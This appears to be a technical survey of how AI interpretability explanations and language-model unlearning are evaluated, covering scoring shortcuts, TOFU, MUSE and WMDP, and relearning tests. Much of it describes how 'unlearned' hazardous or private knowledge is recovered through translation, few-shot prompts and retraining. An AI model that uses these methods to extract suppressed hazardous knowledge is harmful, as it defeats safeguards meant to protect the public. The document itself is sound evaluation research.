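Five of 18 formulas passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. To pass, a formula's score had to fall in more than 90 percent of cases in these experiments and in a matching test on idealized neurons. Correlation passed when computed on all inputs but failed with the mixture of strongest and random excerpts that Bills and colleagues used.

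Balanced accuracy and AUROC, the usual formulas for detection and fuzzing, failed because they barely penalize overly broad descriptions of neurons or latents that rarely fire. Suppose a latent fires on one excerpt in 10,000, and its description fits those excerpts and an equal number of others. The description's precision is 0.5, but its balanced accuracy is 0.99995 because it is wrong about only one in 10,000 of the excerpts on which the latent doesn't fire.

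The test adds random extra labels, but real descriptions are usually too broad in a meaningful way, such as "animal" for "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and found nearly identical results. They consider passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for a formula to be good.

Computing a correlation over all inputs requires judging whether each one fits the description. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of judgments needed for vision models to about a thirtieth of what uniform sampling requires for similar accuracy. They showed people mostly the pictures likely to affect the result, then reweighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling.

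### Correct descriptions of trivial patterns

A description can also be accurate without telling us anything about what the model learned. OpenAI's announcement already noted that most of the neurons with scores above 0.8 were "not very interesting". Heap and colleagues tested this more directly by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained version of each with four other versions.

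- For the initial version, they used the weights that Pythia had before training began.
- For the fully randomized version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- For the partly randomized version, they did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output.
- For the control, they kept the trained weights but gave the network a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no word had a consistent identity.

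The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, with AUROC as the metric.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random networks' reconstruction measures were also generally closer to the trained network's than to the control's. The pattern held when some of the SAEs were trained on ten times as much text, and when the number of latents was varied.

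The explanation score was also insensitive to SAE quality. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and only four latents active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its explanation scores were similar.

The median fuzzing score did fall, to 0.55, when Paulo and colleagues applied an untrained SAE to a trained language model. Fuzzing scores can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one, but they often don't show whether the language model has been trained.

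In the control, where words had no consistent vectors, the scores fell sharply. This suggests that latents from a random network score well because the network still converts each word into a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent fired on "trainers" and another on "papers".

The structure of the input can also survive random weights. Suppose a word's vector is a sum of a few directions, as the superposition hypothesis assumes. Multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives

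*W*(*a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + …) = *a*₁(*Wf*₁) + *a*₂(*Wf*₂) + …

This is also a sum of a few directions, with the same coefficients, so an SAE can find sparse structure there too. Small experiments suggest that the nonlinear steps in networks may make activations look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the random networks mainly preserve this structure or add to it.

### Token entropy and the one-layer result

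Heap and colleagues expected the latents from trained networks to be more abstract, so they measured how widely each latent's firing was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, in the excerpts where the latent fires most strongly. The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on only one token, and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight tokens.

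Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way, and many of these networks' latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

The control also had high entropy, however, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. The control's latents fired on many unrelated tokens, and their descriptions scored poorly. The trained network differed in having a group of latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, latents that fired on more tokens generally had worse descriptions. A researcher could therefore learn more from entropy and explanation scores together than from an average explanation score.

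According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues got a different result in 2023, when explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer network from a random one. This fits Heap and colleagues' own finding that random networks scored relatively low in the smallest Pythia model, and that the gap between trained and random networks narrowed in larger models. They suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe whether or not the network has learned anything.

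The evidence comes from one family of models, with one model writing the descriptions, and Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds only on the smallest Pythia. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. Descriptions of latents in random networks can be correct, and someone who only wants to know when a latent fires can still use the score.

### Scores that don't require the description

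*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined whether the test items give away the answers. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of latents along with their scores. A typical fuzzing test there has 20 excerpts on which the latent fires and five on which it doesn't, and the software marks the two kinds differently.

1. In an excerpt where the latent fires, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest in that excerpt.
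2. It counts all tokens with any activation in those excerpts, takes the average per excerpt, and rounds up to get a number *n*.
3. In an excerpt where the latent doesn't fire, it marks *n* tokens.

Weakly active tokens raise *n* but don't receive marks, so excerpts had an average of 3.6 marks when the latent didn't fire and 1.9 when it did. Chen wrote a rule that ignores both the description and the text, and answers "no" if an excerpt has exactly *n* marks and "yes" otherwise. On 1,001 tests of 500 latents from GPT-2 small, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same tests.

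The comparison gives the rule an advantage, because Chen gave it the value of *n*, which the judges did not have. Another rule used only the marks visible in each test, answering "yes" when an excerpt had fewer marks than the most heavily marked excerpt in the test. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the judges. On a small set of tests from Gemma, the results were too uncertain to establish an advantage. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them, but a fixed version of the scoring software produced the same marks on every item.

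Other kinds of test have similar flaws. Neuronpedia usually centers an excerpt on the token where the latent fires most strongly. A simulator that predicts firing only on the middle token reached an average correlation of 0.732. In OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL, the five excerpts with the strongest activations come first. On 400 neurons, predicting firing on every token in those five excerpts and none in the rest scored 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. GPT-4 couldn't have used this shortcut because it didn't see the order of the excerpts.

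### Whether judges use the shortcuts

Counting marks inflates published scores only if the judges do it, and the evidence suggests that they mostly ignore the number of marks. Chen rebuilt the test items so that excerpts had the same pattern of marks whether or not the latent fired. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001. A judge that relied on marks would also have scored well with any description, but Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.51 with random ones.

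Automated scorers may rely on shortcuts. The other original judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an excerpt where the latent fired if the middle token had no mark, which might mean that it used position. A model trained as a scorer may also learn shortcuts. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's excerpts without descriptions, and it reached 83 percent of the score of the same model trained with them.

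Chen did not show that published rankings are wrong. The rankings of 49 latents by their scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on excerpts cut at random positions were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But this test was weak, and it failed to detect a shortcut that Chen had added to half of the latents. In another experiment, removing the shortcut barely changed the difference in scores between two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B.

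### Reporting the best rule that ignores the description

Chen proposes reporting each score beside the best score that any rule achieves on the same items without using the description. A score counts as evidence about the description only if

score with the real description > score of the best such rule ≥ score with a shuffled description

Like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, this comparison shows how much of a score a judge could get for the wrong reason. It doesn't prove that any particular judge did so. Llama 3.1 70B's score didn't depend on the number of marks, but it was below the counting rule's score on the original items, so those items couldn't show that the model had used the description.

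To improve the test items, Chen recommends cutting excerpts at random positions and giving both kinds of excerpt the same pattern of marks. On excerpts cut at random positions, no rule based on a fixed position had a correlation above 0.015. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively.

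The result also depends on which rules researchers try, and they won't try a shortcut nobody has noticed. And the comparison doesn't show whether a correct description concerns something the model learned. A latent in an untrained network that fires only on "trainers" could pass easily, so researchers would still need to compare the trained network with a random one.

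## Accuracy on the material a model was meant to forget

Researchers usually measure unlearning by a model's accuracy on the material it was meant to forget. This accuracy can be low even when the model still has the knowledge, because the model may refuse to answer, produce nonsense or fail only on the wording used in the test.

### Matching, removal and suppression

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for three different goals.

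- Matching: the altered model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set.
- Removal: the weights no longer contain the fact, so nobody can recover it from them.
- Suppression: the model rarely reveals the fact when people ask about it.

Suppose a company trains a model on a file about Nikolai Abilov, an invented author born in Astana in 1952, then adds a filter that replaces any output containing Abilov's name with an apology. This achieves suppression, because users who ask about the author born in Astana learn nothing. It doesn't achieve removal, because the weights are unchanged, or matching, because a model not trained on the file wouldn't apologize. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) put this question to such a model in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, and it made up an answer.

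An unlearned model that matches one retrained without the target data can still produce what it was meant to forget. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey because its training data include people's own photographs of him. Researchers often call retraining the gold standard, but it is too expensive for large models, and someone still has to decide which documents count as being about Mickey Mouse.

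### Gradient difference and RMU

Gradient difference is one of the simplest unlearning methods. Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction loss, *L*. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, by minimizing

−*L*(forget set) + *L*(retain set)

Raising the loss on the forget set makes the original answers less likely, but it doesn't require the fact to disappear from the weights. That loss has no upper limit, so training can keep improving its objective by making those answers even less likely, even after this starts to damage other abilities. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this method and three others, and saw models start to produce gibberish after two passes through the forget set.

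RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's activations instead of targeting its answers. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. In its later form, it minimizes

‖*h*(forget text) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(retain text) − *h*₀(retain text)‖²

Here *h* is the altered model's activation vector at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the original model's, *u* is a fixed random vector, and *c* and α are constants. On hazardous text, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless vector every time, while on other text the activations stay near their original values. An early version, called CUT, pushed the activations toward those of a model told it was a novice in the subject.

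### What TOFU counts as success

TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else, and training a comparison model without the forgotten authors takes little compute.

For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark computes

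truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the reworded correct answer

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, the ratio is 0.5. This can detect what Maini and colleagues call an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model answers wrongly but still considers the right answer as likely as before.

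A statistical test then compares the distribution of truth ratios with the distribution from the model that never saw those authors. The p-value is called forget quality, and a high value counts as success. A separate score, model utility, combines nine measurements on the other authors, real authors and general facts.

In January 2024, none of the four methods worked. When Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors, forget quality never exceeded 0.01 out of a maximum of 1. When models had to forget more authors, some scored well but had become useless for anything else. By June, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors.

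TOFU's target is for an unlearned model to match one that was never trained on the material to be forgotten. This is more demanding than low accuracy, but a high p-value shows only that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found no difference. By the standard formula for this test, with two authors and 40 questions, the two models' cumulative score distributions can differ by as much as 30 percentage points without reaching significance at the 5 percent level. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points.

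### What MUSE counts as success

MUSE, from Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, uses real text: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures how closely a model can continue passages from the forget set and how well it answers questions about them, scoring both by word overlap with the correct text. It also tests whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forget set:

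privacy leakage = (AUROC of altered model − AUROC of retrained model) / AUROC of retrained model

The AUROC measures how well the probability the model assigns to a text distinguishes forget-set texts from unseen ones. A strongly negative result means the model still assigns too high a probability to the forget set. A strongly positive one means it assigns an abnormally low probability, which also reveals that the texts were in the training data. The other three criteria are performance on the retain set, performance as the forget set grows, and performance as deletion requests accumulate.

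The table gives results for the news articles, with privacy leakage in percent.

| Model | Continuing forgotten text | Questions on forget set | Privacy leakage | Questions on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent on forget set only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |

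The retrained model never read the forgotten articles, but it scored 33.1 on questions about them because a wrong answer can share words with the right one. That score, rather than zero, is the baseline for perfect forgetting. Gradient ascent scored zero because it destroyed the model's ability to answer anything. Gradient difference scored 31.0, which looks almost perfect on the forget-set questions alone. But it halved performance on the retain set, and its effect on the forgotten articles was easy to detect.

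### What WMDP counts as success

WMDP has several thousand multiple-choice questions (4,157 in an early version) on knowledge that might help someone cause serious harm with biology, chemistry or computers. The experts who wrote it left out the most sensitive material, so the questions are a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Unlearning counts as successful if accuracy falls toward 25 percent, the level expected from guessing, while the model keeps its scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam, and on a test of conversation.

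CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. The best of three competing methods lowered biology accuracy to 45.2 percent. In later results, RMU lowered it by a similar amount, from 63.7 to 31.2 percent.

The MMLU average obscured some of the damage from unlearning. RMU lowered accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, but virology is one of 57 subjects, so this reduced the average by less than half a percentage point. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method removed too much introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

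### What a fall to 25 percent shows

On WMDP, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. Accuracy of 25 percent shows that the model doesn't favor the correct letter with this prompt. A model that knew nothing about the subject would score 25 percent, but so would one that always chose A, or one that still had the knowledge but scrambled any input it recognized as hazardous, which is close to what RMU trains a model to do.

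To check whether the method had merely hidden the information, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the altered model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as evidence that the information was not just hidden. But the method distorts the activations on text about the material the model was meant to forget, so the probe results show only that the distortion worked, and the weights may still contain the knowledge.

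A model that guesses on four-choice questions gets about 25 percent right, so accuracy far below that is a warning sign. A model that scores 3 percent must be refusing, producing invalid answers or avoiding the correct ones. A high score is also hard to interpret. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that WMDP measures answers to questions, not harmful action.

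### Small changes that expose damage or surviving knowledge

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 percent used separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31 percent. The researchers then made small changes that an ordinary user might make by accident.

One test on TOFU paired a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author in a single prompt. The retrained model made up an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to say "I don't know" about forgotten authors refused to answer either. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions, answered both correctly in one example, revealing the name it was supposed to withhold. More often, it refused both. Plain gradient ascent, which had looked worse on the standard test, was hardly affected by the pairing.

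One test on WMDP changed only the retain questions, replacing one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes Covid-19. The correct answer remained, and the new option was irrelevant. RMU's accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28 points, to nearly chance. A version with extra adversarial training scored below chance.

The original model's accuracy generally rose with these changes, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. Unlearning therefore caused the weakness, rather than language models' general sensitivity to wording. The result shows that RMU responds to words associated with the forget set, even in harmless questions, and that the standard retain questions rarely contain such words. It doesn't show that hazardous knowledge survived.

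Methods can also score well on these benchmarks by exploiting their format. A filter like the one in the Abilov example, which searches questions and answers for forgotten authors' names, correctly handled at least 99.7 percent of TOFU's forget questions and all of its retain questions. On WMDP, the classifier in an early version of ECO had learned to look for the word "college". The testing software introduced each question with its topic, and many of the harmless topics were college subjects. Without that introduction, the classifier was right only 37 percent of the time, worse than chance.

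### Changing the format of the questions

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested whether changing the format of the questions could bring back the answers. They translated the questions, reworded them, or added five solved questions on another subject before each one. They tested two methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU is related to gradient difference and raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's outputs on other text close to the original. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the most effective format for each model.

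| Model and questions | Original | After unlearning | Best changed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with LLMU, WMDP computer security | 46.6 | 1.0 | 17.8 (Farsi) |
| Llama 3 with LLMU, WMDP biology | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 (Hindi) |
| Llama 3 with RMU, WMDP biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 (five solved questions) |
| Zephyr with RMU, WMDP biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 (Hindi) |
| Llama 3 with RMU, general biology | 69.6 | 13.6 | 37.6 (five solved questions) |

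The more than tenfold rises in accuracy in the first two rows are misleading because both models started far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. They started that low partly because Doshi and Stickland usually kept training until accuracy was under 20 percent. Even the larger rise, nearly eighteenfold, ended at only 17.8 percent. The table reports the best result from many formats, so luck may explain some of the smaller gains.

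Accuracy on the questions that a model answered is more informative. On computer security, the LLMU model answered only about 2 percent of the questions in English. In Farsi it answered about 38 percent and got 46.8 percent of those right, almost the same as the original model's overall accuracy. The questions it answered may have been easier than average, but it looks much more likely that the model had stopped answering than that it had lost the knowledge.

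The evidence against RMU from rewording is weaker. In both formats, the RMU version of Llama 3 was right on about 30 percent of the WMDP biology questions it answered, only a little better than guessing. Rewording alone therefore doesn't show that the model kept much of this knowledge. Doshi and Stickland found stronger evidence when further training on ordinary web text restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

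### Later confirmation and new tests

Later work has mostly confirmed these criticisms. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested four methods, including RMU, on TOFU's smallest forget set. All four achieved some forgetting on the standard measures, but prompts written to extract the answers still had average success rates of 73 to 84 percent, compared with 87.5 percent for a model without unlearning. These rates are not ordinary accuracies, because a judge model scored how much each response revealed.

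*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 methods for making models forget private data such as email addresses. Most methods changed mainly the last layers and left activations in the middle of the network almost unchanged. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that the benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and WMDP test only whether someone can recover the data by asking questions, not by putting examples in the prompt or training the model further.

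Researchers have also begun to change the tests. *Cascade* (2026) asks for each of 400 TOFU facts in 11 ways, including paraphrases, indirect questions and partial clues. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adds paraphrased questions and replaces word overlap with ratings from a judge model. DUSK, a benchmark described in the survey, uses forget and retain documents with shared content, so a method can't succeed just by separating two unrelated topics. These changes make it harder for a method to appear to suppress information when it doesn't, but the tests still measure only suppression. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats such tests as evidence of how far forgetting extends, not as proof that the information is inaccessible.

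### When suppression is enough

Suppression may be all a developer needs. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the right to be forgotten. The court accepted that Google could comply by removing links from the search results shown in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Google only had to "seriously discourage" people from finding the links by searching for the person's name. A company that offers a model only through its own website could make a similar argument.

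Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, consider suppression sufficient to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text under ordinary conditions. For hazardous knowledge, they require the unlearned model to be equivalent to a retrained one, which none of the methods they reviewed achieved. That standard makes sense when attackers have the weights, but it seems too strict when people can only send prompts.

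The argument for suppression depends on several conditions.

- The purpose must concern what users see. If someone objects that a company trained on their data without consent, hiding the data doesn't address the complaint.
- Users must not be able to download the weights or train the model further. A company that lets customers train its model would have to apply unlearning again afterward.
- The service should not reveal the probabilities of possible answers, since a model that answers wrongly may still rank the correct answer highly.
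- The tests must cover the languages, formats and mixed questions that users will try, including determined users if the stakes are high.

WMDP was designed for models available only through a company's service, although under its threat model attackers can see the scores the model gives to possible tokens. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the altered model and letting approved researchers use the original. They acknowledge that their method doesn't stop people from restoring the removed knowledge in a model whose weights are public.

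## Relearning as a test of whether knowledge was removed

If an unlearned model fails questions about the forget set but answers them after brief further training, the training may have made knowledge still in the weights accessible again, or it may have retaught knowledge that unlearning had removed. Doshi and Stickland found that training on ordinary web text restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. This suggests the knowledge was still in the weights, but only if the web text didn't contain the answers.

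Early relearning tests were hard to interpret because they retrained models on the forgotten material itself. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a test that retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. Other researchers counted how many training steps a model needed to recover. But *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that nobody knows how many steps would distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge.

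### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's solution is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the rest.

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another.
2. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Retrain the model on T only.
5. Test it on V.

Suppose T includes the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain (1975), and V includes the year Pac-Man came out (1980). Knowing the first date doesn't help anyone guess the second. If the model can give the second date again after training on the first, it must have kept the second through unlearning. This can happen if unlearning taught the model a general tendency to get dates wrong. Training on T reverses that tendency, which also brings back the dates in V.

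Deeb and Roger define removal by a condition on mutual information:

I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights before unlearning, *U*(θ) is the weights afterward, and *Y* is the correct answer to a question, treated as a random variable. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. A model trained in that world would have slightly different weights, but after perfect unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights which year was correct. The condition applies only to questions that are practically impossible to guess, since general knowledge rules out some answers, such as a founding date a million years ago.

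Nobody can compute this mutual information for a real language model, so accuracy on V is a proxy for it. If T reveals nothing about V, high accuracy on V shows that the weights still contain the answers. Accuracy near chance is weaker evidence of removal, because another method might still extract the answers.

### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarize the result as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

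The original model also goes through retraining, so any benefit from practicing the question format raises both accuracies.

Suppose that after retraining, the original model answers 75 percent of the questions in V correctly and the unlearned model answers 69 percent correctly, up from 30 percent before retraining. The recovery rate is 69/75, or 92 percent. If unlearning had removed the facts completely, the model would guess among four options, and the rate would be 25/75, or 33 percent, rather than zero. The formula therefore somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. As a share of the original model's advantage over guessing, recovery is (69 − 25)/(75 − 25), or 88 percent.

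Papers also use the word "recovery" for different quantities. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) adopts the retraining test but defines recovery as accuracy after retraining minus accuracy before it. By that definition, recovery in the example is 39 points.

### At least 88 percent for pretrained knowledge

Deeb and Roger used four sets of multiple-choice questions. The model, usually Llama 3 8B, had learned the facts tested by the first three sets during pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text.

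| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into ten broad subject areas | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions left after strict removal of overlaps | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

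T contained four parts of the data and V contained one, each with 157 questions. For MMLU, T covered four subject areas and V a fifth, so the model might be retrained on one academic field and tested on another. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5 percent of its original value.

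Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent on pretrained knowledge. If the denominator were 75 percent, as in the example, a rate of 88 percent would mean an accuracy of 66 percent, or about 82 percent of the original advantage over guessing. Each accuracy is uncertain by up to about 5.5 points, and Deeb and Roger reported the best result from several learning rates and training lengths, so luck probably raised some scores slightly. Neither problem is large enough to change the conclusion that most of the knowledge survived.

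The need to protect other abilities doesn't explain the failure. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, retraining still recovered most of the dates. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released and recovered most of the lost accuracy. This contradicts the conclusion Li and colleagues drew from their probes.

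### Facts added by fine-tuning

On Random Birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was under 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. The rate's denominator can't exceed 100 percent, so accuracy on V for those two methods was also under 35 percent, not far above guessing.

This matters because popular benchmarks also use facts that researchers add by fine-tuning. The unlearning survey *SoK* (2025) reports that TOFU and MUSE do this because new knowledge is easier to control and separate from what the model learned in pretraining. But Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse. A model may have read a fact many times in different contexts during pretraining, while it learned an invented birthday from a few similar sentences shortly before the test. A method could therefore remove invented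 facts but only hide facts from pretraining, which are the ones developers usually want to remove.

Low recovery might also mean that the facts were hidden in a way that retraining couldn't reverse. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that was sure to have hidden knowledge. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 percent, while accuracy on other invented birthdays stayed at 82 percent, so the model was hiding particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83 percent, which makes it more plausible that the low recovery rates reflect removal. However, Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

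### Recovery from loosely related data

Hu and colleagues studied whether someone without the relevant answers could recover them by retraining a model on harmless material, which they call benign relearning. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then retrained it on questions about those authors, leaving out any mention of one chosen book by each. When given a list of one author's books to complete, the original model produced "Le Petit Sultan", the unlearned model "Tensor Law", and the retrained model "Le Petit Sultan" again. In a similar experiment, Llama-2-7B produced the name "Hermione Granger" again after retraining on Harry Potter passages that didn't contain it.

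Success rates exceeded 70 percent after light unlearning and fell as unlearning went on longer. These results are convincing because a model is very unlikely to guess an invented title.

Their experiment on WMDP is harder to interpret. They retrained models on general paragraphs that were based on public articles and did not directly answer the test questions, then had GPT-4 rate the models' answers from 1 to 10. In one case, the average rating rose from 1.27 after gradient ascent to 6.2 after retraining. But the unlearned model had been producing garbled text, so part of the increase may come from better writing rather than recovered knowledge.

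Hu and colleagues used a simpler experiment to explain why related data helps. They trained a model to memorize lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", applied unlearning to the lists, and retrained the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". After 17 training steps, the model produced the pair every time if it had occurred seven times in the original data, 23 percent of the time if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not broken the association between them.

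Shared sentence structure may matter more than a shared topic in recovering forgotten knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten TOFU authors and then tried to recover their full names by retraining it on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered none of the forgotten names, while the second quickly brought them back.

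### Whether T reveals anything about V

The T and V test depends on the two sets being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this for Random Birthdays by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its highest accuracy on V was 31.2 percent. The best of several settings will usually beat the 25 percent expected from guessing, so T seems to have revealed little or nothing about V. The model had no hidden birthdays to recover, so its accuracy is the right null baseline.

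An error in an earlier version of the paper shows how sensitive the results can be to the choice of facts. A few names in Random Birthdays appeared more than once, with different birth years, and retraining recovered the facts after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered most of the facts unlearned with gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

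Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that this null baseline can fail on a widely used benchmark. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictitious authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although the model had never learned the answers. They attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the data. There were ten questions per author, so some training questions might also have helped the model answer others about the same author. Either way, part of the recovery in a relearning test on such data could come from retraining alone.

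Nobody can run the same check on pretrained facts, because any model good enough for the test already knows many of them, so the evidence for those facts is indirect. In the MMLU experiment, T and V came from different subject areas, so training on T is unlikely to have taught the model the answers in V. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model unlearned with RMU, which scored 29.9 percent on WMDP's biology questions. After training on just five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so reteaching can explain very little of that gain.

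### Whether retraining only restores the answer format

Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. Retraining may therefore have restored the model's ability to answer such questions, but with that ability alone it would still have to guess. To score near its original accuracy, it must also know the facts. If unlearning damaged only the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, the facts were still in the weights, which is what the test is meant to detect.

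Yoon and colleagues found direct evidence that unlearning often works this way. They divided each forgotten answer into standard phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. During unlearning, the probability of the phrasing fell much faster than that of the name. Retraining on other authors' names restored the phrasing, and the forgotten names returned too. When they reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the model lost the phrasing and the names at a similar rate. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, retraining no longer recovered the names.

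The choice of format still affects how much a test finds. Feng and colleagues report that models generally need fewer examples to recover when the retraining data has the same format as the unlearning data, so a mismatch could make hidden knowledge look removed. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but could not get it to complete sentences about the same material. Choosing the right option shows that information remains in the weights, but not that someone could get the model to write it out.

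### When forgetting is reversible

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if brief retraining brings accuracy on the forget set almost back to its original level. It is catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set also collapses. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

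A single unlearning request usually caused mild, reversible forgetting. A hundred successive requests did much more damage, and the result depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. Before relearning, Yi-6B, an open model, looked similarly damaged after gradient ascent at two different learning rates. At the moderate rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 9.1 percent and returned to 80.0 percent after relearning. At six times that rate, it fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1 percent, but the model had also lost nearly all its accuracy on the retain set.

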